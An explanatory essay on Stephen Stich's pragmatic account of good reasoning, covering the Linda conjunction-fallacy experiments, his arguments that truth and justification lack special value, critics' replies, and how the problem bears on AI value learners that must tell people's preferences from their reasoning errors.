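# Judging reasoning by its results: the pragmatic evaluation of cognitive systems and the value of truth

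## What makes one way of reasoning better than another

Epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief, has always included the question of what separates good reasoning from bad. The question applies to scientific method and to everyday inferences, such as guessing a stranger's occupation, reading a symptom or forecasting an election. Most philosophers have answered that good reasoning leads to true beliefs, that it obeys logic and probability theory, or that it yields justified beliefs. In *The Fragmentation of Reason*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1990) rejected these answers and proposed judging reasoning as we judge tools, by how well it serves the person who uses it. His critics have defended the older standards and added new ones, and psychologists and decision theorists have joined the argument. Designers of artificial intelligence face the same problem when they build systems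 that infer people's preferences from their choices, because some of those choices are mistakes.

A reasoning strategy is a repeatable way of forming and revising beliefs, and a cognitive system is the set of all the strategies a person uses.

### The conjunction problem

Stich came to the subject through psychology. In a précis also titled *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Stich (1991) recalled reading about experiments in which bright people, in unthreatening surroundings, did badly at reasoning tasks. The best known of these experiments is about an invented woman called Linda. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described her to students as an outspoken and very bright single woman of 31, a former philosophy student who had cared about social justice and marched against nuclear power. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda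 is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and also an active feminist, and 85% chose the second.

That answer cannot be right as a judgment of probability, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If B is "Linda is a bank teller" and A is "Linda is an active feminist", then P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B without A). Since no probability is negative, P(A and B) can never exceed P(B). This is the conjunction rule, and it holds whatever one believes about Linda and whether or not feminism and bank work are related. Nobody can state the correct probability that Linda is a bank teller, but the rule still limits which pairs of answers are consistent.

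Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to a shortcut they called the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how probable a description is by how well it matches their picture of the person. A separate group of 88 students ranked the descriptions by resemblance alone, and 85% ranked "feminist" above "feminist bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". Adding "feminist" to "bank teller" makes the description match the picture better but reduces the number of people it covers.

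Perhaps, though, the students had misread the question and taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". To test this and other excuses, Tversky and Kahneman tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations", with these results:

| Task | Respondents | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
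| Rate them again, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale, after several statistics courses | 64 graduate students | 36% |

Training helped only where respondents could easily see that one class contained the other. When the two statements were in a list of eight, doctoral students in decision science broke the rule almost as often as novices did (85% against 89%). The wording of the question also mattered. In a problem about a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, the figure dropped to 25%.

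Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, still found the effect in adults in three new studies. Asking people to think aloud reduced their errors about characters like Linda, but not their errors in a game with stated odds, where they compared one player's chance of drawing a winning poker chip with the chance that both members of a team would draw one.

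Tversky and Kahneman called a judgment a "fallacy" only if most people who made it would agree, after an explanation, that they had made a real error, that the error lay in their thinking and not in the wording, and that they should have known better. Many respondents who gave the popular answer met this test. A group of 24 physicians, who had made the same mistake about patients' symptoms, seemed surprised and dismayed when they saw it. But one student accepted the rule and dismissed the error, saying, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." The test depends on what people will concede, so it does not catch a person who concedes nothing.

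The popular answer can still be useful. If a friend asks what Linda is up to these days, "she's a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" is a more informative guess than "she's a bank teller", and only slightly less probable. Tversky and Kahneman granted this, but doubted that it explained their results, because people also made the error when they chose bets. In the bets, the popular answer has a practical disadvantage. The bet on the bank teller pays whenever the bet on the feminist bank teller does, and sometimes when it doesn't, so anyone who wants the $10 and takes the narrower bet gives up some chance of winning it for nothing.

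People kept this habit even when real money was at stake. In a related problem, students chose a sequence of colors to bet on in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. The options included red, green, red, red, red and the same sequence with a green in front. The longer sequence has a mix of colors that looks more typical of the die, but it cannot come up unless the shorter one does too. Among the 125 students who played for a real $25, 65% chose the longer sequence, compared with 62% of those who only imagined the prize.

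So reasoning might be called bad because it breaks a rule or because it harms the reasoner. In the first Linda task, the students broke a rule but, as far as anyone knows, lost nothing by it. In the die game, they broke the rule and reduced their own chances of winning. Much of the dispute about good reasoning is over which of these grounds matters.

### How people reason and how they should

Experiments can show how people reason and which lessons change their reasoning. But whether a change is an improvement is a normative question, about how people ought to reason, and counting answers does not settle it. In *Cognitive pluralism*, Stich distinguished two kinds of pluralism, one for each question. Descriptive cognitive pluralism is the claim that different people, or people in different cultures, form and revise their beliefs in significantly different ways. Descriptive monists accept that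 some people are quicker or cleverer than others, but hold that the underlying processes are much the same in everyone. Normative cognitive pluralism is the view that there is no single best way to reason for everyone, because quite different systems may be equally good. Both claims come in degrees, and a person can accept one without the other. Stich noted that some social scientists who believed they had found alien patterns of reasoning refused to rank them below their own, while others called them "primitive" and remained monists about good reasoning.

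If people do reason differently, it becomes important to ask which ways of reasoning are better. Stich showed this by comparing reasoning with grammar. Most of us think that one language is as good as another and that people should speak the one their neighbors understand, but few of us would say the same about ways of reaching conclusions.

Relativism is a narrower view than normative pluralism. In Stich's *Epistemic relativism*, an account of good reasoning counts as relativistic if its verdicts depend on facts about the person or group doing the reasoning. A pluralist who holds that two systems are equally good for everybody is therefore not a relativist. Some respectable accounts are relativistic, including reliabilism, which ranks a system by how well it produces true beliefs and avoids false ones, since that depends on the user's environment. Stich imagined two people deceived by Descartes'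 demon, a spirit that feeds its victims systematically misleading perceptions. The one who had always reasoned sensibly now forms many false beliefs, while the one who had always reasoned madly may do better. More ordinary circumstances, such as whether a society has writing or organized scientific disciplines, can also change which system works best. For a given person in a given setting, though, a reliabilist will nearly always rank one system above another, so relativism does not imply that people may reason however they like.

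All of this presupposes that people can reason badly, but some philosophers have argued that no experiment could, in principle, show that they systematically do. If they are right, psychologists have misread the Linda answers and there is no defective reasoning to improve. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, answered three such arguments. He found two in the work of Daniel Dennett, who, he thought, had at least flirted with both. According to the first, crediting someone with beliefs already means treating that person as fully rational, so a creature that inferred irrationally would have no beliefs and would not be inferring at all. Stich replied that we readily credit people with inconsistent beliefs, provided that we can imagine making the same error ourselves. He cited a card puzzle that only five of 128 university students solved, and subjects who understood the task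 and vigorously defended a wrong answer. According to the second, natural selection favors strategies that generally yield true beliefs, such strategies are rational, and so evolved creatures must reason rationally. Stich denied both premises. Selection rewards reproductive success, which false beliefs can sometimes serve, and a strategy that usually gets the right answer can still be irrational outside the setting in which it evolved. The third argument came from L. Jonathan Cohen, who held that a theory of how people ought to reason and a psychological theory of their underlying competence both rest on their intuitions about particular inferences. The two theories must therefore coincide, and every error is a lapse of performance, like a slip of the tongue. Stich objected that competence in reasoning may vary between people as competence in language does, which would leave Cohen with many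 theories of good reasoning and no way to choose among them. He added that if a stupid inference accords with someone's competence, then the competence is stupid too. The reply to Dennett's first argument relies on an account that Stich had only begun to work out, but the reply to Cohen needs little more than the possibility that people differ, and Cohen had offered only a brief suggestion that competence may be innate to rule it out.

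### The standards on offer

A standard of good reasoning specifies what reasoning should deliver, and one can ask why anyone should want that. A thing has intrinsic value for a person who wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value for a person who wants it for what it leads to. Most people want money for what it buys, while many want their children to be happy for no further reason. In his 1991 précis, Stich illustrated the distinction with a genie who offers to change how your mind forms beliefs so that you have more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Would you accept, and if so, would you want this for its own sake or for what it would bring you? Stich thought that most people, once they saw the matter clearly, would not find the offer especially tempting for either reason.

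There are five competing standards for judging ways of reasoning. Some philosophers analyze what we mean when we call a belief justified, and prefer the strategy that yields more justified beliefs. Veritists take true belief to be the basic good and judge reasoning by how much true belief it produces. Strategic reliabilists hold that excellent reasoning is efficient, reliable across many situations and directed at significant problems. Defenders of formal consistency, the standard behind the usual verdict on the Linda answers, require beliefs and choices to obey logic, probability theory and the rule of expected utility. Under that rule, a person weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. On Stich's pragmatic account, one strategy is better than another for a person if it is more likely to bring about what that person intrinsically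 values.

Stich had not always held the last of these. In 1985 he thought that criticizing an inference means comparing it with the principles that experts in reasoning accept after reflection, much as we correct a layman's physics by a physicist's. This view explains why psychologists feel entitled to mark the Linda answers wrong, but not why a person should care what the experts accept. It also depended on reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of rules and particular judgments, which Stich had given up by 1990.

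A case from the 1985 paper shows how far the standards can diverge. The psychologist John Garcia and his co-workers gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavor and then made them ill with radiation. After one such episode the rats avoided the flavor, and other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. The rats were wrong about the cause. Stich suspected that in the wild, too, most of their illnesses come from infections that food does not carry, in which case the strategy produces more false beliefs than true ones, if a rat's aversion counts as a belief at all. He had no figures on disease in wild rats, but his argument did not depend on them. He argued that natural selection could favor such a strategy even if it produced mostly false beliefs, since a rat that avoids ten harmless foods loses less than a rat that eats one poisonous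 one. A veritist must rate the strategy lower for its errors, unless the few true beliefs count for more, but it does well if judged by whether the rat survives.

### The same question for a value learner

A value learner is a system that infers what people want from what they do or say, in order to act on it. It typically represents those wants as a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. A person's choices depend on their beliefs and reasoning as well as their wants, but the system observes only the choices. Its designers must therefore decide which choices express a want and which are errors.

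Suppose a woman can win $10 by betting either that Linda is a bank teller or that Linda is a feminist bank teller, and she chooses the second bet. She puts the probabilities at 5% and 4%, so the first bet is worth 50 cents on average and the second 40 cents. If she wants only money, she has made a mistake. If she also enjoys backing the statement that suits Linda, and that pleasure is worth more to her than 10 cents, she has not. She makes the same bet in both cases, but a system acting for her should switch her to the first bet next time if she wants only money, and leave her alone if she enjoys the second bet enough to make up the difference.

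More observation will narrow the possibilities. The system could explain the conjunction rule and see whether she changes her mind, but that may depend on how it explains the rule. When Tversky and Kahneman gave students arguments for and against the shorter sequence of die rolls, 76% of 88 students endorsed the valid one. When they did the same for the Linda problem, 65% of 58 students preferred the invalid argument from resemblance.

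Tversky and Kahneman thought that the same mental processes produce both good and bad judgments, and they suspected that "incoherence is more than skin deep". They did not share the hope of the statistician Dennis Lindley, who said that inside every incoherent person a coherent one is trying to get out. If Tversky and Kahneman are right, a system cannot work out everything a person would choose without error by subtracting the errors from the data. The designers have to specify an idealized reasoner, whose choices they treat as correct where the person's own choices differ, and for that they need a standard of good reasoning.

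The system then overrules different people depending on the standard it uses. The bet does not fail a test of formal consistency alone, since a taste for apt bets makes it consistent. To count it as a mistake, the designers must also assume that she wants only the money. On the pragmatic account, the system would have to know what she values to judge whether her reasoning is good, but it is studying her choices to find that out.

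## Stich's argument that neither truth nor justification is worth wanting

Stich argued that most people, once they thought about it, would have no special reason to want their beliefs to be justified or true, although these two standards from the list above hardly seem to need a defense. Barry Loewer, a philosopher who rejected this conclusion, pointed out that it would also cast doubt on the views that scientists should look for true theories and that lying is wrong.

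### The genie's offer

Stich imagined the genie introduced earlier offering us either more true beliefs and fewer false ones, or more justified beliefs and fewer unjustified ones, and asked which changes we would want.

The genie removes the other considerations that usually affect such a choice. People who want to reason better normally need time, teaching and a good memory, and someone who turns down a statistics course may simply be busy. The genie's changes take no effort and always work. They also affect only our minds, since he does not make more of our present beliefs true by changing the world. If we want true beliefs as such, his offer of more of them should tempt us.

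Stich's arguments about justification and truth follow the same plan:

1. We have reason to accept the offer only if we want the promised beliefs for their own sake or for what they lead to.
2. Our notion of justification (or truth) is one of a large family of similar notions, and we have this one only because our culture happened to hand it down.
3. Most people who see this clearly will not want justified (or true) beliefs for their own sake.
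4. Nor is there good reason to think that justified (or true) beliefs serve people's other aims better than the beliefs that a rival notion would favor.
5. So most people have no reason to accept the offer.

### Reflective equilibrium

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed an influential account of justified inference. He wanted to solve David Hume's problem of induction, which is to explain why the fact that bread has nourished us gives us any reason to expect that it will nourish us tomorrow. Goodman held that we justify an inference by showing that it follows a valid rule, and justify a rule by showing that it yields inferences we accept. When a rule and an inference conflict, we revise one of them until they agree. John Rawls later named this agreement reflective equilibrium. In *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, Stich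 (1988) took Goodman to mean that this agreement makes a rule justified, rather than merely being evidence that it is.

If Goodman was right, we should be willing to call every rule that reaches equilibrium justified. Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, argued that some plainly bad rules reach it too. A gambler who has lost all evening on one number may back it ever more stubbornly because he thinks it is due. He reasons this way regularly, and he would probably endorse the rule that a result becomes more likely the longer it fails to appear. Henry Coppée endorsed this rule in a logic textbook, writing that when a face of a die has not come up in many throws, "the chances of its coming up are stronger and stronger". The rule agrees with the practice of people like these, so it is justified on Goodman's account.

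Stich and Nisbett gave two more examples. The children of very tall parents are on average closer to normal height than their parents, because parents' height predicts children's height only imperfectly, but most people expect them to be just as tall on average. In the second example, 581 of 664 patients who received a treatment recovered, as did 287 of 328 untreated patients. Both recovery rates are 87.5%, so the figures are no evidence that the treatment works. Many people who see figures like these conclude that it does, and defend their answer by citing the large number of treated patients who got better.

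Stich and Nisbett admitted that they had better evidence that people follow such rules than that people would endorse them on reflection. In 1988 Stich argued that this did not matter. If being justified is nothing more than reaching equilibrium, then any rule that reached it would be justified, however silly. So his objection requires only that someone could reflect on the gambler's rule and still keep it.

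Whether people still accept these rules on reflection may depend on who guides the reflection. Stich and Nisbett agreed that one can often talk a gambler out of his rule by asking how past throws could affect the next one. But they had also made a few people doubt their rejection of the rule, by arguing that a fair coin must make up for a run of heads with extra tails. They stopped before they had converted anyone, for what they called obvious moral reasons. The trial was informal, but it fits Tversky and Kahneman's finding that most students preferred an invalid argument about Linda to a valid one.

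Their own solution was the appeal to experts that Stich still made in 1985, which gives the gambler's opinion no weight. But if "justified" meant "accepted by the experts", a rebel who said "the experts reject this rule, but it is justified" would be contradicting himself, when he is at most foolish. Stich and Nisbett therefore concluded that people who call a rule justified mean that it fits the considered practice of whichever group they think appropriate. They accepted that some disputes about justification would then be more like political disputes, with no rational way to settle them.

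Stich later gave up this account as well. Experts could come to endorse absurd rules under the influence of ideology or drugs, and a group might choose a charismatic madman as its expert. Defining experts as the people who reason well would be circular, because good reasoning is what we are trying to explain. Other philosophers proposed that a person's rules should also fit that person's views about meaning, knowledge and metaphysics. Stich thought this would let in even more strange rules, since many people are deeply attached to outlandish philosophical views.

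In each of these objections, Stich appealed to our sense that a rule is not justified even though it passes the proposed test. The objections count against particular descriptions of our notion of justification, and a better description might avoid them all. But Stich had come to think that even a perfect description would not help anyone decide how to reason.

### The family of notions like justification

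Alvin Goldman gave a more careful description in his book *Epistemology and Cognition*, where he held that a belief is justified if the mental process behind it would produce a high enough ratio of true beliefs to false ones. A process can do well in one world and badly in another, so he had to specify in which worlds to judge it. He chose "normal worlds", meaning worlds in which our general beliefs about what sorts of things exist are true.

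Goldman's choice matters for the two victims of Descartes' demon described earlier. The sensible victim's way of reasoning would produce mostly true beliefs in a normal world, so his beliefs are justified on Goldman's analysis. Suppose we define JUSTIFIED* beliefs in the same way but judge the process by the world in which the person actually lives. The sensible victim's beliefs are then not JUSTIFIED*, though the madman's may be. We would also get a new notion each time we moved the threshold or changed another part of the analysis.

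Stich's argument needs Goldman's account of justification to be only roughly right. If it is, our notion of justification is one of a huge number of possible notions, and Stich saw nothing special about it except that we happen to have it. He thought most people who realized this would no longer want justified beliefs for their own sake. They might still want them for what they lead to, and since people want so many different things, nobody could prove that justified beliefs are never useful. But it would be surprising if the notion we inherited were more useful than all its rivals, and Stich knew of no persuasive argument that it is. If the genie offered him a choice between more justified beliefs and more JUSTIFIED* ones, he would not know which to take.

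Wesley Salmon had earlier made a similar point about induction. P. F. Strawson had argued that it is easy to show that induction is reasonable, since part of what we mean by calling a belief about the world reasonable is that induction supports it. Salmon replied that it was then unclear why anyone should want to be reasonable. Most of us care instead about whether our methods help us achieve our ends. Stich extended Salmon's reply to all attempts to settle how we should reason by analyzing our words for good reasoning. He imagined a people who reason differently from us and also judge reasoning by different standards. If their reasoning meets their standards and ours meets ours, we still do not know which way of reasoning to use.

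Some anthropologists and philosophers have reported that peoples differ in how they judge knowledge and belief, but Stich (1991), in *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies*, explained that he had used cultural diversity only to make the problem vivid. The rival notions are possible standards whether or not anyone uses them.

Followers of Wittgenstein hold that justification has to stop somewhere, and that anyone who asks why we should want justified beliefs has not understood the word "justified". Stich agreed that justification has to stop somewhere, but not that it has to stop there, because we can still ask whether the beliefs we call justified make us happy or help us predict and control nature. He admitted that he had no argument against people who want justified beliefs for no further reason, and called them epistemic xenophobes.

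A better defense of justification is that it leads to truth. Goldman defines justification in terms of truth, so anyone who wants true beliefs has a reason to want justified ones. Stich replied that justification would then matter only because truth does. Even if Goldman had misunderstood the word "justified", a person who wants true beliefs would be just as interested in which ways of reasoning produce them. This reply works, but it makes Stich's case against justification depend on his case against truth.

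### Truth and TRUTH*

The argument about truth is easiest to follow if we assume, as Stich did, that each belief is a brain state. A brain state is true or false only if it is linked to a way the world might be. An interpretation function supplies this link by assigning to each belief the condition under which it is true. If *b* is a belief and *f* is our ordinary interpretation function, *b* is true if and only if the condition *f*(*b*) holds. If we use a different function *g*, we can say that *b* is TRUE* if and only if the condition *g*(*b*) holds.

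Stich's example was the belief he would express by saying "Thales drank water". One part of this belief stands for an ancient sage and another for a substance, and either part could stand for something else. In the table below, XYZ is the name philosophers give to an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes just like water but has a different chemical composition. Stich did not name the other ancient figure, so Pythagoras is only an illustration.

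| Interpretation function | "Thales" stands for | "Water" stands for | Condition assigned to the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Thales | H2O | Thales drank H2O |
| With a different person | Pythagoras | H2O | Pythagoras drank H2O |
| With a wider substance | Thales | H2O or XYZ | Thales drank H2O or XYZ |

Since both men presumably drank water, all three functions give the same result for this belief, but they can differ on others. If "Thales" stands for Pythagoras, the belief that Thales came from Miletus is true but not TRUE*, because Pythagoras came from Samos.

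On Stich's account, the function that ordinarily pairs our brain states with the conditions under which they are true depends partly on causal history. "Thales" stands for Thales because a long chain of people passed the name down, and "water" stands for H2O because that is the stuff people have been drinking and talking about. Stich found these links so complicated and quirky that he doubted the function relying on them was special. A genie who offered us more true beliefs would be giving us more brain states that this particular function happens to match with the facts. Stich thought most of us would not want that for its own sake.

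Stich said that nobody had shown justification to be the most useful notion in its family. He made a stronger claim about truth, saying that some rival notion was bound to be more useful. Although true beliefs usually serve us well, they sometimes do harm, as when a traveller's correct belief about a departure time puts him on a plane that crashes. We can define TRUTH* so that it agrees with truth except in cases like this, where it favors the belief that would have done the person more good. We would be better off with a few more TRUE* beliefs and a few fewer true ones. William Lycan accepted that such notions exist, but doubted that natural selection could have designed a mind to aim at them.

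In a review of Stich's book, Miriam Solomon (1994) objected that he had shown at most that there is more than one acceptable notion of truth. If so, we could give up the idea of a single correct set of true beliefs and still care about truth. She added that he had shown only that an occasional true sentence might be false under a rival notion (false*), not that the two notions could favor wholly different beliefs. In *Replies to Critics*, Stich himself described most true* beliefs as also true, and the exceptions as more useful.

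This overlap strengthens the claim that some TRUTH* is more useful than truth, because TRUE* beliefs keep nearly all the advantages of true ones. But it weakens the claim that truth has no value for its own sake. Someone who learns that TRUTH* differs from truth in a few odd cases may decide that those cases do not matter to her and still care a good deal about the rest. Stich could choose a function that gives very different results, such as one that assigns every name to the wrong person. But TRUTH* is then less clearly a serious rival to truth, because a person could compare the two definitions and still prefer one, and people sometimes want something for its own sake while knowing that it is arbitrary.

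So the argument depends on a prediction that most people who understand what truth is will stop wanting it for its own sake. Michael Bishop, one of the few commentators who accept Stich's arguments, predicted instead that we would remain attached to true belief even after we had seen that true belief did not deserve this attachment. Stich replied that Bishop had no evidence, and that it is notoriously hard to predict what people would value in circumstances very different from any we have observed. But Stich had offered no evidence for his own prediction either, and it is just as hard to test.

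### Mental states that are neither true nor false

Stich also had an argument that does not depend on comparing truth with its rivals. He argued that our ordinary interpretation function applies only to minds fairly similar to ours. It assigns no truth condition to a mental state whose parts lack the right causal links to the world, or combine in ways unlike any we use. Such states might store and process information without being true or false, and some minds that have them might be extraordinarily useful to their owners. He concluded that it is "very conservative" to value true beliefs, because people who do so are attached to minds like the ones they already have.

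Chen (2012), in *Why We Care Whether Our Beliefs Are True*, rejected the claim that people who value true beliefs for their own sake must leave such states out. One reason to agree is that people want many things for their own sake, and wanting true beliefs does not stop someone from also wanting happiness or power. If the genie offered someone who values truth a mind that would make her much happier but have no true beliefs, she could accept and still regret the loss, much as people take good jobs far from their friends. Stich's argument is effective against anyone who judges minds by truth alone, but it does not show that truth should count for nothing.

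### Valuing several notions at once

Goldman suggested that if speakers of other languages judge reasoning by other notions, we might add theirs to our own instead of choosing among them. Stich distinguished learning to apply a standard from valuing the beliefs it favors. He imagined a culture that values beliefs in some area for agreeing with a revered text. With training, he could become very good at identifying the beliefs that agree with it, just as he could learn another culture's words for relatives, but he would not value a belief any more for agreeing with the text. If Goldman meant that we should value everything that any such standard favors, Stich found the idea bizarre.

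Ernest Sosa later made a similar proposal in response to work by Stich and his colleagues on how different groups use the word "knowledge". Sosa said that if two groups mean different things by the word, we can value both things, just as we can value owning both a river bank and a bank that holds money. He saw no more conflict between the groups than between someone who rates cars by economy and someone who rates them by speed.

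Stich had two answers. The first was that a person with limited resources may be able to afford only one of the banks, and must then decide which she values more. Similarly, she will sometimes have to choose between a belief that counts as knowledge in one sense and a belief that counts as knowledge in the other. The second was that rules about what we may or should believe cannot be combined as easily as things we value. Suppose the rule is that we should believe something whenever it counts as knowledge. If a belief counts as knowledge in one group's sense but not in the other's, we should hold it on one reading of the rule but not on the other.

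Stich is right that a list of things to value is not yet advice about how to reason, and Sosa gave no guidance on how to choose between them. But having to choose between two things does not make either worthless. A buyer who can afford only one of the banks may have good reason to want both. So Stich's replies show that we need a way to weigh standards against each other, but they leave open whether true or justified belief should have some weight.

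### Truth in one's own terms

Gilbert Harman thought that Stich had attacked only one notion of truth. Stich's argument about Thales concerns what Harman called transcendent truth, which we can apply to anyone's beliefs if we have a way of interpreting them. Harman distinguished this from immanent truth, which applies only to thoughts that a person can have in their own terms. For someone who has the concept of water, the belief that Thales drank water is immanently true if and only if Thales drank water. They can understand this without comparing interpretation functions or tracing the history of a name.

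In reply, Stich used the point about unfamiliar minds, not the one about rival interpretations. He imagined a schoolboy who does not know what a valence is. When a scientist believes that hydrogen has a valence of +1, the boy's notion of immanent truth does not apply to that belief, because he cannot think it. The genie offers to teach the boy many new scientific concepts quickly and painlessly, along with beliefs that leading scientists share. If the boy values immanent truth, he should refuse, because none of the new beliefs could be immanently true by his present notion. Stich called people who value immanent truth for its own sake "epistemic reactionaries".

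Stich's reply shows that immanent truth is a poor guide for someone deciding whether to learn new concepts. The boy might say he wants his beliefs to be true in whatever terms he will have when he holds them. But to think the genie's offer a good one, he has to trust that beliefs he cannot yet understand will be true, and for that he needs a notion of truth that applies beyond his present concepts. The reply gives less support to the argument about Thales. Someone who wonders whether Thales drank water, and wants to believe it only if he did, already has all the concepts she needs. The existence of other interpretation functions gives her no obvious reason to give up that wish.

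### Turning the argument against desires

Harman also said that it was easy to turn Stich's argument into an argument against caring whether our desires come true, but he left the details to the reader. Goldman made a similar suggestion. One way to work out the argument is to treat desires, like beliefs, as brain states. A desire is satisfied if the condition that our ordinary interpretation function assigns to it comes about, and we can define SATISFACTION* with a different function. If the existence of TRUTH* gives us reason not to care about truth, the existence of SATISFACTION* should give us reason not to care whether our desires are satisfied. That would be a serious problem for Stich, because he wanted to judge reasoning by whether it brings about what people value.

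Stich said that this objection had worried him for a long time, but that he failed whenever he tried to fill in the details. The genie in his argument changes our minds and not the world, so a parallel genie would change how we form desires, so that the world as it is would satisfy more of them. Stich compared this offer to Stoicism, in which people who cannot have what they want learn to want something else. Hardly anyone would find it tempting, so he could accept that we do not value satisfied desires in this sense.

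This answers the objection as Stich understood it. A mother who wants her sick child to get better would not let the genie remove that desire, because she wants the child to be well, not just to have a satisfied desire. A defender of truth might say the same about belief. When the mother wonders whether her child is better, she wants to believe that the child is better only if the child really is, and she isn't thinking about interpretation functions. Stich could reply that the cases differ. The child's health is a fact about the world, whereas having a true belief is a relation between the mother's mind and the world, and we need an interpretation function to determine which of her brain states is the belief that her child is better.

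But if so, we need a way of interpreting the mother to say which of her brain states is the desire that her child get better. She has no difficulty identifying it, because she can simply think about her child. Anyone else who wants to judge her reasoning by what she values has to interpret her to work out what her desires are for. If our ordinary way of interpreting people is as arbitrary as Stich claimed, someone who used a different one could reach a different view of what she wants, and so of how well she reasons.

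## Judging reasoning by what the reasoner values

If neither justification nor truth makes one way of reasoning better than another, we need another way to tell good reasoning from bad. Like Bacon, Descartes and Hume, Stich worried that people often reason poorly, and he wanted a theory that would help us decide how to educate children, reform intellectual institutions and change our own habits of thought. When making such decisions, he wanted to know which choice was most likely to lead to "states of affairs that I find intrinsically valuable".

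The last chapter of *The Fragmentation of Reason* turns this wish into a general test. It treats reasoning strategies as tools, and the best one for a person is the one most likely to bring about what that person values for its own sake. Stich's examples, which Solomon quoted in her review, were health, happiness and the welfare of one's children. He thought we are probably biologically disposed to value these, and that people differ in what else they value. In 1988 he had written that many of us care whether our thinking leads to true beliefs, gives us power over nature or makes us happy. He later predicted that few people would go on valuing truth for its own sake once they understood what it was, but under this test anyone who does should count true beliefs among the results that matter.

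### Feasible alternatives

On Stich's view, people reason well if their cognitive system is at least as good as any feasible alternative, meaning any that they could use under some appropriate set of constraints. A mind that drew every logical consequence of its beliefs might serve us better than our own, but nobody can have one, so we don't reason badly just because we fall short of it. Labinaz (2016), in *Questioning Stephen Stich's Epistemic Pragmatism*, quoted Stich's condition for a negative verdict, that there must be an alternative that "is both pragmatically superior and feasible".

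Which constraints are appropriate depends on why we are asking. Stich, borrowing a phrase from William James, said that we should look for the "cash value" of the question, meaning what we might do differently depending on the answer. A doctor who has to read a scan this afternoon should compare only the methods she can use then, while a medical school planning its courses can include methods that take a year to learn. The two comparisons may give different results for the same doctor without either being wrong.

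The account also explains why anyone should care about reasoning well, which the appeal to experts did not. Labinaz reports that Richard Samuels, Stich and Luc Faucher made this point in 2004. Good reasoning is desirable because it helps us get what we already want. The explanation depends on defining good reasoning by its results, so it will not persuade a critic who defines it differently.

### The account as an expected value

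Stich's phrase "most likely to achieve" is precise enough when a person has one goal that she either reaches or misses. When she has several goals, or pays a price in time and effort, we also need to know how much each outcome is worth to her. We can then write the value of a strategy *s* for a person in circumstances *c* as an expected value:

V(*s*) = Σ P(*o* | *s*, *c*) × *u*(*o*)

The sum covers all possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *s*, *c*) is the probability of *o* if she uses the strategy in those circumstances, and *u*(*o*) is what *o* is worth to her. The probabilities are the real chances, whatever she believes about them, so she can be wrong about which strategy is best for her.

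Suppose she can answer a question in two ways. A slow strategy gives the right answer 95% of the time and takes 30 minutes, while a quick one gives the right answer 80% of the time and takes 1 minute. Each minute is worth 1 to her, and a wrong answer is worth nothing.

| Worth of a right answer | Slow strategy | Quick strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 − 30 = 65 | 80 − 1 = 79 |
| 1,000 | 950 − 30 = 920 | 800 − 1 = 799 |

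The slow strategy is more accurate in both rows, but it is better for her only in the lower one. It adds 15 percentage points of accuracy and takes 29 minutes longer, so it is better for her when a right answer is worth more than 29 ÷ 0.15, or about 193, minutes of her time.

Which strategy is better depends on her surroundings as well as the stakes. If she moves somewhere unfamiliar and the quick strategy is right only 60% of the time, its value at the lower stakes falls to 59, and the slow strategy is better. In an emergency, where each minute she spends subtracts 10 from a strategy's value, the quick strategy is better even at the higher stakes, by 790 to 650.

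Suppose a woman wonders whether a remark of hers offended a friend, and she wants peace of mind, which is worth 100 to her, rather than a right answer. She can go over the evening and ask the people who were there (the slow strategy), trust her first impression (the quick strategy), or assume that her friends never take offense (the hopeful strategy). The hopeful strategy takes no time and is right half the time. The slow, quick and hopeful strategies leave her with peace of mind 40%, 60% and 90% of the time.

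| | Slow | Quick | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of peace of mind | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Minutes taken | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Value if she wants only peace of mind | 10 | 59 | 90 |
| Value if she also wants to keep the friend | 485 | 459 | 340 |

If she wants only peace of mind, the least accurate strategy is best for her, and Stich would accept that. The last row adds a friendship worth 500, which she keeps only if she judges the matter correctly. Accuracy then matters a great deal, although she still does not value true belief for its own sake. So before recommending comforting beliefs to anyone, we have to count everything the person cares about.

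Because the formula uses probabilities, one disaster does not make a strategy bad. In Stich's example, a man died in a plane crash because he was right about his departure time. He would have lived if he had thought the plane left half an hour later, but someone who habitually made that mistake would miss many flights, nearly all of which would have landed safely. Labinaz objected that the false belief would have saved the man only by accident. This is a fair criticism of using the example to show that false beliefs are useful, but not of a test that rates strategies by their probable results.

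### What a broken rule shows

The students who chose the longer sequence of die rolls lowered their chance of winning $25, so they chose badly if money was all they wanted. This alone does not show that they are bad reasoners. People also use resemblance to judge strangers, illnesses and neighborhoods, and on the pragmatic account, the quality of this habit depends on how well it serves them in all the situations they are likely to meet. Tversky and Kahneman measured how often people broke the conjunction rule. To conclude that these people reason badly, we would also have to know what they want, how much the habit harms them outside the laboratory, and whether they could use a better method.

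One candidate is to keep judging by resemblance but choose the broader description whenever one description includes the other. Anyone who could do this would win more bets with almost no extra effort. Yet even doctoral students in decision science, who surely knew the rule, often broke it, apparently because they did not notice that it applied. Knowing the rule may therefore not be enough. Asking for numbers of people instead of percentages reduced errors with much less effort, which counts in its favor on the pragmatic account.

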